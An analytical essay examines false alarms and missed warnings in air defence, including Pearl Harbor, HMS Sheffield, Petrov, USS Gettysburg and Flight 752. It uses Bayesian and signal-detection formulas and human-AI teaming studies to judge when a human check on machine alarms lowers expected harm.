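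Invincible's controllers declared Glasgow's contacts false and did not raise the force's air-raid warning to its highest level. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1986), there was some doubt about the contacts because of the spurious ones on previous days, and because the ships had never experienced an airborne Exocet attack. The minister later called Glasgow's detection "the first certain indication of imminent attack".

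Nick Batho, Sheffield's air-defence officer, described his doubts in a 2006 statement, which the Turkish website STRASAM reworked as *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*. He recalled numerous earlier reports of the Super Étendard's radar, and each time the signals had come from British Sea Harriers. According to secret intelligence, Argentina had not yet managed to fit the Exocet to the jet. Batho therefore expected ordinary bombs, which pilots would have to aim by sight, and he had left the operations room to check the cloud height.

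Sheffield's crew could not check Glasgow's report with their own receiver because the ship's satellite transmitter was interfering with it. According to the 1986 answer, Sheffield was sending an urgent signal to another ship, and nobody had judged the threat serious enough to prohibit the transmission. That judgement therefore allowed interference with the equipment that might have shown it was wrong. While the transmitter was on, a threat could approach without the receiver detecting it.

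When Batho got back, a colleague told him that another ship had reported the Argentine radar. He asked whether any British fighters were on that bearing and was told there were none. This was the right question, because the answer largely ruled out the harmless explanation that the signal came from a Sea Harrier, as before.

He still did not fire chaff, the rockets that create false radar targets to draw a missile away. The ship had 48 of them and each pattern used 16, so firing at one more false alarm would have used up a third of her supply. He was also still expecting bombs. By his account, he had only seconds to take in a confused display while the ship's missile director tried and failed to lock on to a target. He was defending himself 24 years later, although he admits that leaving the operations room was a serious error of judgement. His account is also hard to check against what his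 colleagues said at the time. According to MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006), the Ministry of Defence withheld the witness statements when it published the board of inquiry's findings.

Sheffield could have used five minutes to take the same measures as other ships. Glasgow went to action stations and fired chaff, according to the Royal Naval Association's *4 May*, while Sheffield's crew knew nothing of the missiles until lookouts saw smoke seconds before the impact. Coventry also fired chaff, according to HMS Coventry's *Our War*. Batho thinks it uncertain whether his presence would have changed the outcome, and he may be right, since chaff does not always work. The attack killed 20 of the crew and injured 26. A minister confirmed in Hansard (2001) that the fleet's commander had decided not to discipline anyone.

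### The same reasons for right and wrong doubts

Petrov's grounds for doubt overlap with those of the officers who were wrong.

| | Opana, 1941 | Falklands, 1982 | Petrov, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent explanation | American bombers or other friendly aircraft | A spurious contact or a Sea Harrier's radar | A fault in the warning system |
| Distrust of a new system | Among commanders, not on Tyler's part | None recorded, though the form of attack was new | Yes, because the military had rushed it into service |
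| Past false alarms | None recorded, but friendly aircraft were a routine sight on the board | Several days of them | Earlier ones from the same system |
| Was the dismissal right? | No | No | Yes |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to explain how the same reasons can lead to opposite results:

odds of an attack after a warning = odds before it × P(warning | attack) / P(warning | no attack)

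The fraction compares how likely the warning would be during an attack with how likely it would be without one. A run of false alarms is evidence that a warning is likely even without an attack, and so is a flight of friendly bombers due that morning. Either is a sound reason to take a warning less seriously, and Invincible's staff would have been foolish to ignore the previous days when judging each new contact. But a poor record casts as much doubt on a system's true warnings as on its false ones. To tell them apart, a person needs some detail that would probably look different in an attack.

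At Opana, that detail was the size of the flight, and aboard Sheffield, it was whether a friendly fighter was on that bearing. Petrov had the number of missiles and the console's reliability rating.

One way to judge a doubt without hindsight is to ask whether the same reasoning would have dismissed a real attack. Tyler's reasoning would have dismissed almost any group of aircraft, because he did not ask how many there were. The earlier false contacts would have been a reason to doubt any contact Invincible detected. Petrov's general distrust of the satellites has the same flaw, but his argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles does not, since he would presumably have taken a report of hundreds more seriously.

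However, reasoning can pass this test and still rest on a false assumption. Petrov assumed that a real attack would be massive, and Batho expected bombs. Neither man could check his belief at his post, but an intelligence report supported Batho's, so his was arguably better founded given what each man knew. Petrov was luckier, and his reputation for judgement depends partly on that.

Batho can more fairly be criticised for not changing his decision about the chaff after he asked about fighters, because the answer made the usual cause of false alarms unlikely. A doubt is better when the person holding it can say what evidence would remove it, and drops it when that evidence arrives. By his own account, though, Batho had almost no time to reconsider.

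Invincible's controllers had more time. Dismissing the contact at thirteen minutes was defensible, given the false alarms of the previous days and the lack of any other sign. Glasgow's report at six minutes was a different kind of evidence. The earlier spurious contacts had appeared on radar, whereas Sea Harriers had caused the false reports of Argentine transmissions, so a radar error alone would not explain what Glasgow had picked up. If two warnings each multiplied the odds of an attack by five, and their errors had separate causes, together they would multiply the odds by 25. Invincible's controllers therefore had reason to treat Glasgow's report as support for the contact they had just rejected rather than as another false alarm. Coventry's detection added less because, although it made a fault in Glasgow's receiver unlikely, a Sea Harrier's radar could have set off both ships' receivers.

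The consequences of a mistaken doubt also depended on whether anyone else could correct it. Petrov's superiors probably had the alarm too, and could wait for the ground radars. Tyler was the only officer at the centre, so when he stopped worrying about the report, nobody else was left to consider it. He could have doubted the report and still passed it on by telephone.

Tyler's explanation was also very hard to disprove. He had B-17s in mind, but thought they might be off course or working out some problem. If they were not B-17s, they could be other friendly aircraft. Shortly before eight he heard a noise, went outside, saw aircraft over Pearl Harbor and took them for Navy bombers at practice.

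## Incidents in which both machine and crew were partly wrong

The officers on Oahu and off the Falklands dismissed correct reports. In two recent shootdowns, the crews received information that was partly wrong, and their responses were partly wrong too. The American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in December 2024, when several of the systems that should have identified it were faulty. An Iranian missile unit shot down an airliner in January 2020, when its radar was probably showing aircraft in the wrong direction because someone had set it up incorrectly. Both incidents fit more than one box of the grid, so sorting whole incidents may be a mistake.

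### USS Gettysburg

Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, ran air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December 2024 the carrier launched its first strikes of the deployment against Houthi rebels in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Gettysburg fired at two returning F/A-18s between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time (early on 22 December in the Red Sea). The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

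Gettysburg had several ways of recognising a friendly aircraft, and most were working badly. The table draws on Air Force Times and on TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| System | What it should have provided | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from each friendly aircraft | Intermittent failures, including old replies left on the display and no display of Mode 5, the encrypted military code |
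| Link 16 data link | Each aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Frequent losses, including about three hours that evening |
| The ship's main radar | A continuous track of each aircraft | The ship reduced its coverage to land a helicopter, until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D radar aircraft | A view of the area from above | Problems with its radar |

TWZ reports that nobody had properly passed along information about the IFF faults, so the sailors on watch did not know the system was failing. A missile never answers an IFF query. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system gets replies from 19 of 20 friendly aircraft. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the system is failing and gets replies from only half of them, silence is just twice as likely from a missile. If it gets no replies at all, silence is no evidence either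 way. A crew that believed IFF was working could therefore greatly overestimate the chance that a silent contact was a missile, even if it read the screen correctly.

The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. They also thought the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This can reasonably be called automation bias, but in the Patriot cases crews believed a false missile report from the software, whereas here the crew trusted a system that had failed to identify a friendly aircraft.

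People also made mistakes that the equipment did not cause. Observers aboard Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's displays showed the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". Not every unit had received the evening's air-defence plan. The captain was surprised to learn that strike aircraft were also defending the ships, and he contacted his superiors about it. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

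### Information that pointed to friendly aircraft

Some correct information was available outside the ship. At 23:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed missile was showing as a blue, or friendly, track. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. Most of that delay probably made no difference, because the second missile left within about a minute of the first. The warnings came too late to save the first jet, but an immediate order might have stopped the second shot. Investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped it.

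They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the whole incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Navy blacked out much of the public version, so the basis for this finding is hard to judge.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a possible answer in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, one operator aboard Gettysburg did receive a Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar picked the jet up again, someone identified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but he reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and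 the report got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist.

The official findings later confirmed the helicopter landing and the trouble displaying Mode 5. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, which supports Eyer's claim that the software was at fault. Nothing comparable confirms what he says about the two operators. If he is right about them, the crew had good evidence and lost it, and the case looks more like Vincennes than Patriot.

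Eyer adds that the ship's missile system always sent a query before a shot and would not fire at a target that had given a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, the IFF faults both hid the jet's identity from the crew and disabled an automatic safeguard. He concludes that the faults made the engagement "inevitable", but he also writes that an operator who had spoken up might have averted it, which is closer to the Navy's view that the shootdown was preventable.

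### The verdict on the captain

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reports. They judged it against all the information available to him and said he could have understood and reduced the problems with the ship's equipment and training. Admiral Crowe applied a less strict standard to Captain Rogers of Vincennes, judging him by what Rogers had in mind at the time. This grid's coding rule is also less strict than the investigators' standard, which counts what the captain could have found out in the days beforehand.

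The same investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. They said he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team was unable to help him regain it.

The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, crew members who did not challenge a mistake forcefully, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention the equipment, although officials told reporters at the time that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. The summary alone suggests that a crew failed to use a good system, while the Aegis deficiencies suggest that a bad system misled the crew, and each explanation is accurate for part of what happened.

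### Flight 752 and the false north

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied forces. It expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defences on high alert and placed mobile missile units around Tehran, but it kept the city's airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Imam Khomeini airport at 06:12, and less than three minutes later a unit of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, fired at it. All 176 people aboard died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot the airliner down by mistake.

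The best description of the technical fault is in the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020). A mobile radar can measure the direction of an object relative to its own vehicle, but to plot that direction on a map it needs to know which way is north. According to the Iranian investigators, the crew moved the unit and then failed to follow the procedure for aligning it with north. As a result, the display turned everything clockwise by 107 degrees:

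displayed bearing = true bearing + 107°

Flight 752 was south-east of the unit, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west. The airliner was flying north-west on a course of 309 degrees, but its displayed course was 52 degrees, or north-east. An aircraft leaving Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be arriving from the direction of Iraq. The two bearings differ by 107 degrees and the two courses by 103, so the figures must be approximate. Iran's final report, in March 2021, gave the error as 105 degrees.

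Some of what the display showed was correct. The misalignment rotated the picture around the unit, which changes an object's direction but not its distance, speed or height. The display also correctly showed the target approaching, because the airliner was flying roughly towards the unit. Experts consulted for the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) said the misalignment should not have hidden that the aircraft was climbing, which would be odd for an incoming cruise missile. But the Canadian team did not know how precisely this unit showed altitude, so the operator may have had less information than the crew of Vincennes.

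He also may not have been able to identify the airliner electronically. Air traffic control received its transponder signals, but the unit was a Russian-made SA-15, and Russian military IFF typically uses a different radio band from civil transponders. The Canadian team could not establish whether the unit had IFF at all. The unit probably had a camera, though in the dark this might have shown little more than the airliner's flashing lights.

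### From detection to firing

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran gives times accurate to within about three seconds. The operator detected the target at 06:13:56 and tried to report it to a coordination centre 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He decided that the target was a threat and fired at 06:14:41, 20 seconds after the failed call. He fired a second missile 30 seconds later.

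Soon after the shootdown, an Iranian general said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the investigators' times, about 45 seconds passed between detection and firing. That is still very little, but it was enough for the operator to seek approval and notice that nobody had answered. His procedures did not allow him to fire if he could not reach the centre.

The Iranian investigators describe a chain of four events: the misalignment, the failed message, the operator's identification of the target as a threat, and his decision to fire without approval. In their view, the airliner would have survived if any one of them had not happened. Only the misalignment produced a false machine output. The investigators attribute the threat classification to the operator, who drew his own conclusion from the false direction, whereas the Patriot crews followed a machine that had classified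 aircraft as missiles.

### Objections to Iran's account

The Canadian team accepted much of this account. It considered the misalignment likely and found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown or authorised the operator to fire. It objected mainly that Iran had blamed one man and explained too little about everyone else.

Some of the details are also hard to believe. Iran's final report says the misalignment arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54. According to the Government of Canada, a unit moving such a short distance would probably have driven under its own power and would not normally have needed realigning. The error would be easier to explain if the crew had switched the unit off and put it on a trailer, but Iran did not say they had.

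A bigger difficulty is that four other airliners left the same airport on similar paths between 05:00 and 05:39. FlightGlobal called the unit's singling out of Flight 752 a "hazy aspect" of the case. Iran answered that the unit had been on standby until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The Canadian team doubted that a unit would stand idle for over an hour when Iran expected an attack. If it was operating, the four earlier flights should also have seemed to come from the direction of Iraq. The operator should then have asked the coordination centre about them, and the centre should have known where they really were and spotted the misalignment.

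This is a good objection to the claim about standby, but it does not prove that the centre missed several warnings. The Canadian team inferred those earlier conversations from Iran's stated procedures, but the operator did not follow those procedures properly at 06:14 and may not have done so at 05:00 either. The unit's recordings might settle the matter, but Iran has not released them.

Iranian officials suggested that the call failed because the network was jammed or overloaded. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overload more likely, but an overload should also have affected other units, and Iran has not said that it did. Iran's final report also leaves out what the rest of the unit's crew was doing, although an SA-15 normally carries three or four people.

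Canada was not neutral, because it was seeking compensation from Iran for the victims' families. Its team had no access to the crash site or the witnesses, and relied partly on classified information that outsiders cannot check. But its best objections depend on published departure times and how such units normally work, so they do not require much trust in Canada.

### Coding each stage

The table codes both incidents at each stage, with Vincennes for comparison. The first row covers what people put into the machine, or failed to tell its users, before each incident.

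| Stage | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Flight 752, 2020 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Nobody told the watch about the IFF faults | Someone failed to align the radar with north | An operator left the range gate of a separate IFF unit on the airfield |
| Sensor reading | Right, but with reduced coverage until shortly before the shots | Right: a real object | Right: a real aircraft |
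| IFF | Wrong: no valid reply on display. Followed, unless Eyer's sources are right | Unknown | Right on the airliner's track. The separate unit showed a real military code, which an operator attached to the wrong aircraft |
| Track | Blue on the strike group's display: right, but not acted on in time | Direction wrong and followed. Altitude probably right but not acted on | Altitude right but misread |
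| Classification | "Missile": wrong and followed | The operator's own, and wrong | "F-14": a person's guess, which others then read on a display and followed |
| Decision to fire | The captain's | The operator's, against procedure | The captain's |

How each incident is classified depends on which machine output is judged. Gettysburg's IFF gave a wrong output that people followed, as in the Patriot shootdowns, but the strike group's display also correctly showed the jet as a blue (friendly) track, which people did not follow. It is unclear whether software or a person first classified the jet as a missile, though Eyer's account implies a person. If he is right, the machine then displayed a human error to everyone else.

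How Flight 752 is coded depends on which output the coder considers. The missile crew followed a wrong output on direction and probably disregarded a correct one on altitude. The grid does not apply to the classification stage, because as far as anyone knows the machine produced no classification for the crew to follow or reject.

Even the Vincennes incident can be placed in either category. The crew misread correct altitude data, which is why the incident is classed as one in which the machine was right and the crew wrong. But once an operator had typed "F-14" beside the track, colleagues who believed the label were following a wrong output.

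### Sorting hand-overs instead of incidents

Coding only the stage that decided the outcome would give each incident a single verdict. That works if one error was enough by itself, or if the others made no difference. It fails for Flight 752, where all four links were necessary by Iran's own account, and probably for Gettysburg too. On Gettysburg, working IFF could have prevented the first shot. According to the investigators, so could colleagues who already had enough information but did not challenge the mistake forcefully.

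When an incident would not have happened without each of several errors, calling one of them decisive means choosing whom to hold responsible. Iran chose the operator, while Canada emphasised his commanders. The Navy's summary chose the crew and its training, while Eyer gave much more weight to the software. People can reasonably disagree about these choices, and the row in which an incident is classified should not settle them.

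It is better to classify single hand-overs than whole incidents. A hand-over is a point at which a person receives information from a machine and acts on it or passes it on. At each one, it is fairly clear whether the output was right and whether the person followed it, which are the grid's two questions. An incident then becomes a series of entries, which may fall in different boxes.

The grid also needs to allow for hand-overs from people to machines, because as first drawn it treats the machine's output as something the machine got right or wrong by itself. Someone misaligned the Iranian radar, and someone typed the F-14 label into Aegis. In each case, the person who later used the output could not easily see that it rested on a human error. The same is true when people fail to enter information, such as the Mode 1 codes that nobody had loaded at the Patriot battery in 2003.

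Well-documented incidents will yield more hand-overs to sort, so Vincennes, which has tapes, would contribute many more entries than Gettysburg, whose report is blacked out. The number of entries would therefore depend more on record-keeping than on how often people wrongly trust machines. The entries are also not independent. The Iranian operator's belief that the target came from Iraq made his next mistake more likely, so two wrong entries do not mean that he was careless twice.

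The change makes little difference for some incidents. Lieutenant Tyler received one report by telephone and dismissed it, so the hand-over was nearly the whole incident. Petrov's case is almost as simple. But Vincennes needs at least two entries, because its altitude data stay in the upper right box while the F-14 label goes in the lower left.

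## When a human check lowers the expected harm

Sorting an incident's hand-overs shows where the errors were, but not whether the crew's check on the machine was worth having. A crew that can reject a false alarm can also reject a true one and miss a real threat. The check lowers the expected harm only if rejecting false alarms prevents more harm than rejecting true ones causes.

### How often an alarm is true

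Let b be the share of tracks that are real threats. The hit rate, h, is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless tracks that set one off. True alarms then make up hb of all tracks, and false alarms make up f(1 − b). Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives p, the chance that an alarm is true:

p = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose that b = 0.001, h = 0.95 and f = 0.01. These numbers are invented. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are threats, and 95 of those set off an alarm. Of the 99,900 harmless tracks, 999 also set off an alarm. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, so p is about 9 per cent, although the machine classifies about 99 per cent of all tracks correctly. If f falls to 0.001, there are about 100 false alarms and p rises to about 49 per cent.

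The share of tracks that are real threats matters just as much. If half were threats, 99 per cent of the first machine's alarms would be true. Crews can therefore come to trust a system during a heavy missile attack, and the same software can then give mostly false alarms when nearly all the aircraft are friendly.

### When to act on an alarm

Let F be the harm of acting on a false alarm and M the harm of a missed threat. Acting on an alarm causes an average harm of (1 − p)F, and ignoring it causes an average harm of pM. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

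p > F / (F + M)

If missing a threat and acting on a false alarm are equally harmful, acting on an alarm is right only when the alarm is more likely true than false. If missing a threat is 20 times as harmful, the probability that the alarm is true only has to exceed 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. It would then be right to act on the first machine's alarms even though 91 per cent of them are false.

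This rule assumes that acting on a true alarm prevents all the harm and that correct decisions have no value of their own. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work, gives a more general version from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Adapted to threats, it is

P(evidence | threat) / P(evidence | no threat) > ((1 − b) / b) × (value of correctly holding back + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

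If F stands for the whole top of the last fraction and M for the whole bottom, this is the same rule as before.

### What the crew has to add

Now suppose that a crew reviews each alarm. It rejects false alarms with probability d and true ones with probability r, which includes any true alarm it approves too late. Compared with acting on every alarm, the check helps when

(1 − p)dF > prM

The left side is the harm the crew prevents and the right side is the harm it causes. Dividing both sides by r(1 − p)F shows how discriminating the crew has to be:

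d / r > pM / ((1 − p)F)

A crew that sees only the machine's symbol cannot tell true alarms from false ones, so it rejects both at the same rate and d equals r. The average harm then lies between the harm from acting on every alarm and the harm from ignoring every alarm. The crew might still do better than a machine that fires on every alarm, but only if the alarms are so poor that ignoring all of them would be better still.

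Real crews usually know a little more than the symbol shows, such as the track's speed or which aircraft are due back. This makes d slightly higher than r, but the crew may still add very little, even if it looks conscientious.

### Why a better machine needs a better check

Suppose M = 20F and the crew rejects 80 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of true alarms, a ratio of 8. The table applies this check to both invented machines, again over 100,000 tracks.

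| | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| d/r needed for the check to help | 1.9 | 19 |
| Harm the check prevents | 799F | 80F |
| Harm the check causes | 190F | 190F |
| Net effect of the check | Saves 609F | Costs 110F |

The same crew, working equally well, lowers the expected harm when it checks the worse machine but raises it when it checks the better one. The better machine produces only a tenth as many false alarms for the crew to catch, but just as many true alarms for the crew to reject by mistake.

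The crew may also find a better machine's mistakes harder to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). They took pairs of photographs that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, mixed in some true matches, and asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person. At the loosest security setting, the algorithms wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and the volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of these false matches. At the strictest setting, the algorithms make a hundredth as many false matches, but the volunteers accepted 21 per cent of them. The volunteers accepted only 67 per cent of the true matches.

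d fell from about 0.92 to 0.79 while r was about 0.33, so d/r fell from 2.8 to 2.4. Other things being equal, a hundredfold drop in the false-alarm rate would raise the required ratio a hundredfold. The experiment probably overstates r, because it used the true matches that the algorithms had scored lowest, counted "not sure" as a rejection and showed three false pairs for every true one. Trained examiners would probably also do better. But the volunteers accepted more of the false matches at the strictest setting because those faces were more alike. Automation bias cannot explain the increase, since the volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict.

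### The value of independent evidence

A crew can raise d without raising r by consulting a second source. Suppose the crew acts only if that source confirms the alarm. If the source confirms a share h₂ of true alarms and f₂ of false ones, then r = 1 − h₂ and d = 1 − f₂. With invented values of h₂ = 0.98 and f₂ = 0.10, d/r is 0.90/0.02, or 45, which is high enough to make the check worthwhile even with the better machine, which needed a ratio of 19.

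This depends on the source being independent, meaning that its errors do not share a cause with the machine's. Suppose instead that whatever fooled the machine also fools the second source in a share c of false alarms. Then

d = (1 − c)(1 − f₂)

If c is 0.8, d falls to 0.18 and the ratio to 9, so the check now does more harm than good with the better machine. The second source is still just as accurate when tested by itself, so testing each sensor separately would not reveal the problem.

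People and machines that make different mistakes can be more accurate together, even when neither is clearly better alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people with AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made systematically different mistakes.

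Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, worked out how much a person can contribute when approving an autonomous weapon's targets. They defined the person's share of responsibility as

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the machine's classification, Z is whether the weapon engages, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The share is 0 if anyone who knew the classification could predict every engagement, and 1 if knowing it would not help at all.

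In the model, the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of the object, for example how it looks and what it emits. Even with this independent evidence, the person's share fell below 20 per cent once the machine was more than twice as good at telling targets from other objects. When both were accurate and equally good, it was 40 to 60 per cent. The share was the same whether the person had to approve each shot or could only stop it, but the model ignores time pressure, under which those two arrangements differ most.

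The measure captures a person's influence, whether or not it is beneficial, so someone who approved targets by tossing a coin would score 1. Douer and Meyer exclude this case by assuming a rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is, so their figures are a best case. They conclude that people contribute much only if they have information the machine lacks or can judge better than it does, which agrees with the formula for d and r.

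### Vincennes, Patriot and Oko

The crew of the Vincennes raised a false alarm that the machine's data could have corrected. The formulas still apply with the roles reversed. Here p is the probability that the crew's report is true, d is the probability that consulting the data would overturn a false report, and r is the probability that it would overturn a true one.

The altitude readout was an excellent check on the report that the aircraft was descending. If the aircraft had really been diving, the readout would have shown the altitude falling, so r was close to zero. Since it was climbing, two glances a few seconds apart would very probably have exposed the error, so d was high. The readout was also independent of the mistake, because the coordinator's shouts could not affect the altitude shown on another officer's console. Checking the spoken identification against the "F-14" label that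 an operator had typed onto the large screen gave no independent confirmation, because both came from the same report.

Captain Rogers, however, had to decide whether the aircraft was attacking, not just whether it was descending. Even if the readout showed that it was not descending, an attack would still have been possible, as Admiral Crowe argued. The readout would therefore have had a lower d as a check on whether the aircraft was attacking. Looking at it would still have been worthwhile, because it would have taken only a few seconds.

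The battery that shot down the Tornado had the opposite problem. Its crew's second identification query could only repeat the missing reply that had led to the classification, so c was close to 1 and d close to r. Contacting headquarters or waiting could have raised d, but waiting would also have raised r. In the F/A-18 case, the launch left no time to examine the track, so d and r were both zero.

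Even a very low error rate could have made most of Patriot's missile alarms false in 2003. The only figures for a base rate are the Defense Science Board's 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If every sortie had produced one track and Patriot had detected every missile, most of its missile alarms would have been true only if it mislabelled fewer than one friendly aircraft in about 4,600. This is not an estimate of Patriot's actual error rate or of the rate it needed, because many sorties never came near a battery, one flight can produce several tracks, and interference can create a track with no aircraft behind it.

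Nobody has published a usable f for Oko, and nobody could have measured b. The rule for acting on an alarm is still useful because F depends on the action. Starting a bomber's engines on a false alarm does little harm, so Strategic Air Command could reasonably do it in 1980 even if an attack was very unlikely. Launching missiles on a false alarm would have started a nuclear war. The Soviet plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate reduced M, the extra harm of not launching at once. Anyone who thought a mistaken launch at least as bad as a delayed reply should have wanted p above one half before launching. Petrov's own 50/50 estimate therefore did not justify a launch. Of his reasons for doubt, the small number of missiles could raise d more than r, whereas general distrust of the satellites raised both together.

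### Experiments on people and machines deciding together

No military has published d and r for its air-defence crews, so the best evidence comes from experiments, most of them civilian. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

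The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One research group found both patterns using the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent.

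In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, d/r is highest when the person is better at the task than the machine, and lowest when the machine is better, which is when the person most needs to distinguish its correct outputs from its errors.

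*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the 2024 analysis using AI agents that find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people and AI together did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The researchers audited the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The update covers only generative AI, not simple classifiers, so the 2024 analysis applies better to a system like Patriot.

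A human check that lowers accuracy can still lower expected harm if it mostly prevents the worse kind of error. Many of the experiments measure accuracy, which treats every error as equally harmful and so assumes F equals M. Neither analysis shows that a veto over a weapon is a bad idea.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment comparing 236 West Point cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent.

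This looks like a higher d, but the cadets also changed their answers less often in general, and stubbornness would raise both d and r. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this measure of r does not settle which explanation is right. The number of trials matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the advice contradicted the first answer, so the 45 per cent probably includes people who already agreed with the advice.

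Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested the value of independent judgement more directly, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Usually, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In their alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. They simulated this by combining judgements that people had already made without advice. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

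Their figures for cases of disagreement convert easily into d and r.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Rejected wrong AI answers (d) | Rejected correct AI answers (r) | d/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who had seen the advice | 80% | 66% | 1.2 |
| Independent tiebreaker | 47% | 29% | 1.6 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right. The tiebreakers were better at telling the AI's correct answers from its errors, but they still let through more than half of the errors, because people and the AI tended to find the same cases hard. So c, as defined above, was well above zero even though nobody had seen anyone else's answer.

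The tiebreakers did better partly because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time and the study counted all errors equally. On average, the AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements. If accepting a wrong answer were about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, the stubborn advised people would have caused less harm. The better arrangement for a weapon therefore depends on F and M as well as on accuracy. Using tiebreakers also required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

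### Why famous incidents cannot supply the rates

Counting how often crews in well-known incidents caught the machine's mistakes does not give valid estimates of d and r, because d is a share of all false alarms and r is a share of all true ones, while the incidents that become famous are mostly the ones that went badly. If one force's crews face ten false alarms and act on two, and another's face 1,000 and act on two, their values of d are 0.8 and 0.998, but each force has two disasters and two investigations.

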